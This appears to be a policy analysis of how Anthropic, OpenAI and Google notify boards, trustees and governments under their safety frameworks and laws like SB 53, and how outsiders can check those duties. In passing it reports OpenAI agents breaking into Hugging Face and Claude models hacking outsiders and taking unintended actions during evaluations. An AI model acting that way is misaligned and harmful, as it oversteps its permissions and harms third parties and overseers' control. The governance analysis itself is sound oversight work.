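The document only summarizes the framework that OpenAI maintains for the EU Code, so the AI Office may receive promises that the public never sees. A deleted duty to inform the board could in principle survive in the full version. If the summary doesn't mention the duty, an outsider can conclude that OpenAI no longer promises it publicly, but not that it has dropped the duty altogether.

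### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, two months before it rewrote the RSP. In the announcement, Anthropic said that the framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP would remain its voluntary statement of what best practice should be.

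The compliance framework covers radiological and nuclear threats, which version 3.0 of the RSP dropped, and cyberattacks, for which version 3.4 sets no threshold. It also describes how Anthropic responds to safety incidents, as SB 53 requires. The emergency procedures removed from the RSP in February 2026 may therefore survive in the compliance framework in some form, though the law doesn't require the exercises that Anthropic once promised to run. SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe than the RSP, which refers to existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

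The trustees' briefings, the board's copy of each Risk Report and the unredacted version for at least 200 employees have no equivalent in SB 53. The law requires a large developer to describe its internal governance practices but leaves their content to the company, so these duties last only as long as the RSP includes them.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention telling any government that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and SB 53 doesn't require it. The compliance framework could still contain that duty, since an announcement can omit a clause, as the one for version 3.0 did. Ruling this out requires reading the full framework.

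Keeping two documents also affects what Anthropic has to explain. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its official framework must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. Anthropic had named the compliance framework as its official one, so the rule apparently didn't cover the rewrite of the RSP. If it had, Anthropic would have owed a justification for version 3.0 by March 26, 2026, but a general explanation of the rewrite could arguably have satisfied the rule without mentioning the notice.

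California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its official framework, a small sum for companies of this size. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP carries no such penalty. But SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, so Anthropic would risk breaking the law by publishing a false Risk Report.

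In the December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and system cards, "can't be abandoned quietly later". It was right about those practices, but the law did not protect Anthropic's commitment to notify the U.S. government, which the company removed two months later without comment.

### Google's single document

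Google doesn't appear to have a separate compliance framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, tentatively welcomes this. The same staff member had argued earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need to split their frameworks. A single document is easier to check, and if the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is also Google's official framework under SB 53, its promises are legally enforceable. Google would then risk a penalty for releasing a model at a Critical Capability Level without the internal approval that the FSF requires.

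A developer in that position has a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework annually. Version 3.1 of Google's framework replaced a promise of yearly updates with a promise of yearly reviews, which is roughly the legal minimum.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* goes beyond both laws in one respect, because Google's aim to inform governments can apply even if no incident has occurred. It falls short of them on incident reporting, which version 3.1 (2026) mentions only in a passage about learning from models after release. That passage gives no recipient or deadline, so the only deadlines are those in the laws. Google's statement elsewhere that it "may engage" governments where appropriate is not a commitment.

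The legal deadlines have prompted all three companies to write fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that such frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes leave unclear who has authority to decide.

### The federal government in 2026

None of these laws gives the U.S. government the notice that Anthropic used to promise it, but federal officials have since found other ways to learn about new models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced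 models until July 1.

For a model close to release, this arrangement is more useful than the old notice. An agency with access can run its own tests, and a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for weeks has a strong reason to cooperate. But the arrangement is tied to release, so it doesn't clearly cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for internal use. The Information also reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't compare the arrangement's terms with the old clause.

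The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on September 29, 2026, mainly concerns internal checks so far. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might notice that a company had failed to report a dangerous result, but neither step commits a company to notify the government.

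Congress could strengthen notification duties or weaken the existing ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the U.S. government's goal as a federal law that would override the states' separate rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Such a law could therefore end California's reporting duties without any company changing its documents. Anthropic has proposed that developers report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur. It has also proposed that they publish their test results, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months. Under such rules, a federal agency would learn of an incident promptly but might not learn of a dangerous capability until the public did.

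## How to check that a duty was carried out

A duty to inform someone, whether set by a company's framework or by statute, is hard to check from outside because most of the messages are private. The best evidence that a notice arrived is a statement from the recipient. A developer's claim that it sent the notice is weaker evidence, and a description of its usual procedure shows only what it intended to do.

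Several kinds of public record can help.

| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card | What the developer had found by the release date | Who inside the company saw the findings first |
| Risk Report | Whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed a threshold | When the board and the trust received the report |
| Incident post | That the developer knew of an event by the date of the post | When it told its directors |
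| Third-party review | Whatever the reviewer was able to examine | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Securities filing | Statements for which directors are legally liable | What the trustees knew |
| Court testimony | Sworn answers from the people involved | Anything the lawyers didn't ask about |

Board minutes, the trustees' briefing papers, the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the incident reports that developers file with California would settle most questions directly, but they are private. An outsider usually has to work from dates in other documents.

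Companies edit their web pages, so dates need to be checked carefully. OpenAI (2026) lists later additions to the system card for GPT-6 Astra by date, including an appendix added on September 29, which helps readers work out what the card contained at launch. Saving a copy of the page is useful when a company doesn't keep such a list. The date of an incident post doesn't show when a company's directors learned of the incident. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of October 9, 2026 on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. The company must have known about those actions by then, but its directors could have been told that day or months earlier.

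Anyone checking a notice needs to read it as well as confirm that it arrived, because it may be misleading. One of Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic in October 2026 concerned its letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. By Mowshowitz's account of the complaint, Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

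### Four shortfalls in 2024

Anthropic's first RSP required a round of tests every three months. It also required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report deficiencies to the board and the trust each quarter. On October 15, 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the policy and described how it had responded.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
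| Tests finished three days late | The extra time improved the tests | The interval became six months |
| New autonomy tests replaced the placeholder tasks without a policy update | The policy was ambiguous, and the new tests were stronger | The new policy removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability | An internal report disclosed the gaps, and the risk of badly underestimating a model was low | Anthropic began tracking such gaps systematically |
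| Tests in one area weren't designed around the required sixfold safety margin | Nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence | Informal estimates replaced the fixed margin |

Anthropic relaxed both its testing deadline and its safety margin after failing to meet them. It had a fair argument, since rushed tests can make a model look weaker than it is. But meeting the new deadline doesn't show whether the company got better at meeting deadlines, because a round of tests finished three days late under the old one would now be almost three months early.

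Anthropic told the public about the shortfalls on the day version 2.0 took effect. It didn't say when the late tests had been due, so outsiders can't work out how long it took to disclose the delay. It also didn't say whether the officer had told the board or the trust. The directors probably knew by then, because they had to approve the new policy, which dealt with several of the problems. The internal report suggests that someone had raised the third problem before the public disclosure, but Anthropic didn't say who read the report.

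These admissions came from Anthropic's review of its own conduct, so they don't prove that it listed every lapse. Admitting to a three-day delay also does a company little harm. Still, a company that records small lapses is more likely to have a record of large ones, and one of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, version 2.2 of the RSP required it to notify a relevant U.S. government entity. Anthropic also had to share its decision and the supporting reports with the board and the trust before going ahead.

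Anthropic announced the new safeguards publicly, but neither its online log of RSP updates nor the changelog inside the policy records a notice to any of the three recipients. The online log also has no entry for the activation. The next entry after version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) is dated February 10, 2026, and records that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold. Anyone relying on the log to find threshold decisions would therefore miss the activation.

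This is weak evidence that Anthropic failed to send the notices. The policy required it to notify an agency, but not to tell the public it had done so. A private email would have complied and left no public trace. Officials could also have read the announcement, though a public announcement is a doubtful way to fulfill a promise to notify a particular recipient.

The simplest way to check whether Anthropic notified the government is to ask it which agency it told and when, then ask the agency to confirm. A freedom-of-information request might also work, although U.S. agencies can withhold confidential business information. Until someone checks, there is no good basis for saying whether Anthropic kept its promise to the government while it lasted. A director and a trustee could each confirm when the board and the trust received their papers without revealing the contents.

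### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required very little notice of that summer's two main events: the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the discovery that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. No clause requires anyone to report such a finding to a government or a board member, even a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

OpenAI told the public about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, though the framework set no deadline for doing so. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says that OpenAI concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. Few notices in this field show so clearly both when the company reached its conclusion and when it told the public.

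There is less evidence that OpenAI notified the government. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model, but this plan doesn't show that any agency had already been told. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", which is better evidence because the official spoke for the recipient. The remark shows that the administration knew about OpenAI's plans in August, but not which office received the information, on what day or in how much detail.

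In its posts of August 7 and September 1, OpenAI mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee. It uses "we" even for the judgment that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", so readers can't tell whether the advisory group recommended release or leadership overruled it.

Going by the public posts, August 7 is the latest plausible date for the directors to have found out, since any who followed the news would have known by then. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra on September 3, so the SSC had almost four weeks to demand documents, or two days if its members waited for OpenAI to confirm that Astra was Critical. OpenAI said in 2024 that leadership would brief the committee on the evaluations of major models, but neither post mentions a briefing on Astra.

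OpenAI's actions after the break-in are the best clue to how far up the company the incident was reported. In its September 1 post, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the incident and had held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on August 28. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported on August 19 that the company's largest planned run was on hold. Stopping work on that scale is expensive, so someone senior almost certainly knew about the incident and approved the pause. This doesn't establish whether the SSC was told.

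METR's investigation of the incident, published in August, examined how the agents behaved but not who notified whom. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more about the notices. The state sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the case reaches discovery, the state could request the emails and board papers that would show when each notice was given. Much of what the public knows about the SSC's work comes from court testimony in Musk v. Altman.

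### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its RSP. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of the report, doesn't specify which part. It was presumably the part about automated AI research, because Anthropic had told investors eight days earlier that it had met the threshold for that part.

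| Date | Document | What Anthropic disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2 | First amendment to its share prospectus | It might soon meet the threshold, but had not judged any current model to be over it |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

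The first row comes from 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, and the other two from Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, though they look contradictory, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. Version 3.4 of the policy allows for this, since Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

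Anthropic could meet every threshold in the policy without approval from the board or the trust, because it needs their approval only for decisions it justifies by marginal risk analysis.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had a duty to get an outside review. The policy requires one when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that its rate of progress had crossed the threshold but that its newest released model had not. On the public evidence, then, the requirement did not apply to any model, though Anthropic may have had an unreleased one that qualified. Anthropic wrote that it intended the threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model, so it apparently did not plan for a case where it met one but not the other.

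The policy's section on external review includes a condition about redactions, but its table of thresholds omits it. Beside this threshold, the table lists Anthropic's plan to publish Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party. That column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, but an employee or investor could easily mistake the entry for a promise of outside review once the company meets the threshold. Even when the policy doesn't require a review, the trust could still request one itself.

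So the activation did not automatically require approval or a review, and Techkoll's summary mentions neither. Anthropic might have sought either voluntarily, but the public statements about the threshold don't show that it did.

The best evidence about the directors comes from securities law. A majority of a company's directors must sign its registration statement, and directors can be liable for material falsehoods in it. This gives them a strong reason to know what it contains, although the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear. Most of Anthropic's board had very likely heard about the threshold by November 10. This is an inference, because a representative often signs amendments on the directors' behalf, and signing a prospectus is not the same as approving a Risk Report.

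We can't infer the same about the trustees, because they don't sign the prospectus. They should have heard at one of their regular briefings, but that could have been before or after the decision, or they could have learned of it from the newspaper instead.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to develop new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

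The RSP requires delay in some circumstances but also leaves Anthropic free to pause for other reasons, so the delay does not by itself prove that the policy worked. Anthropic's chief executive presents the company's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This suggests, but does not prove, that the company was not acting under the commitment to delay. Either way, no separate duty to tell the board or the trust applied.

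The next Risk Report may provide useful evidence. If both bodies have to approve it, Anthropic could publish the dates of their approvals. Revising the policy would be another occasion to consult the trust. According to 杨, in early November Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over AI development.

### The yearly compliance review

Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the RSP's "main procedural commitments". This review is well suited to these questions because it covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgments about risk were right.

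A reviewer with the right access could check in an afternoon whether these duties were carried out, but outsiders can't check. To confirm that Risk Reports were shared promptly, the reviewer would need to know when the chief executive and the RSO approved a report and when the directors and trustees received it. To confirm the quarterly updates on noncompliance, the reviewer would need four sets of board papers. A reviewer covering May 2025 could also have looked for the notice to the U.S. government, if they considered that a main commitment.

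That condition is a weakness because the policy doesn't list the main commitments or say who chooses them. The policy also doesn't explicitly require this reviewer to be independent beyond being a third party. The detailed conflict-of-interest rules and the trust's right to approve the choice of reviewer appear in the section on reviews of Risk Reports.

The larger problem is that Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result of its compliance review. Its online log of RSP updates lists no such review through May 26, 2026. One may well have taken place, and an unpublished review can still help the board, but it doesn't show the public whether the company kept its promises. Publishing a list of duties and the date Anthropic performed each one would reveal hardly any secrets.

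### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed that AI companies admit outside "embedded evaluators" with employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff members had this access and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

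OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic's compliance review | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When they look | About once a year, after the event | While work is going on | During agreed assessments |
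| What they could confirm about a notice | That Anthropic sent it, and on what date | What staff knew, and when | Whatever falls within their scope |
| What the public hears | No promise to publish | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | The assessors' reports, possibly redacted or late |

An evaluator who is present when a test produces an alarming result can see how quickly staff hear about it and whether anyone tries to play it down. An annual reviewer working from files would probably miss that. But employees don't normally read board minutes, so with employee-like access METR's staff might be able to confirm that a Risk Report was finished on a Monday but not whether the trustees received it that week. Bank examiners routinely read the minutes of a bank's board, so Anthropic's comparison would be more accurate if METR had the same right.

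A formal reviewer must receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, so if the reviewer published the date of receipt, outsiders could estimate when the board and the trust were due to have the report. METR has already commented on Anthropic's risk reporting. In October, a heading in Mowshowitz's newsletter summarized METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. That verdict is about the substance of the reporting, so it doesn't show whether the board received a report on time.

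### The trustees' own account

The trustees are supposed to receive several of these notices, so their account would be better evidence than anything Anthropic's management could publish. They have a regular place to give it in the company's public benefit report. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a two-page commentary from the trust, followed only by the appendix. In the twelve pages before the commentary, the company assesses its own progress toward five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, president Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

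The report is about Anthropic's charter, so the commentary is not an audit of the RSP, and the RSP doesn't require the trustees to account for what they have received. Because the trustees have no financial stake in the company, a general assurance that they feel well informed would be some evidence that the notification duties were carried out, but it wouldn't show that a particular report arrived on time. For that, the trustees would have to say when they were briefed, when they received each Risk Report, and whether they had asked for an outside review.
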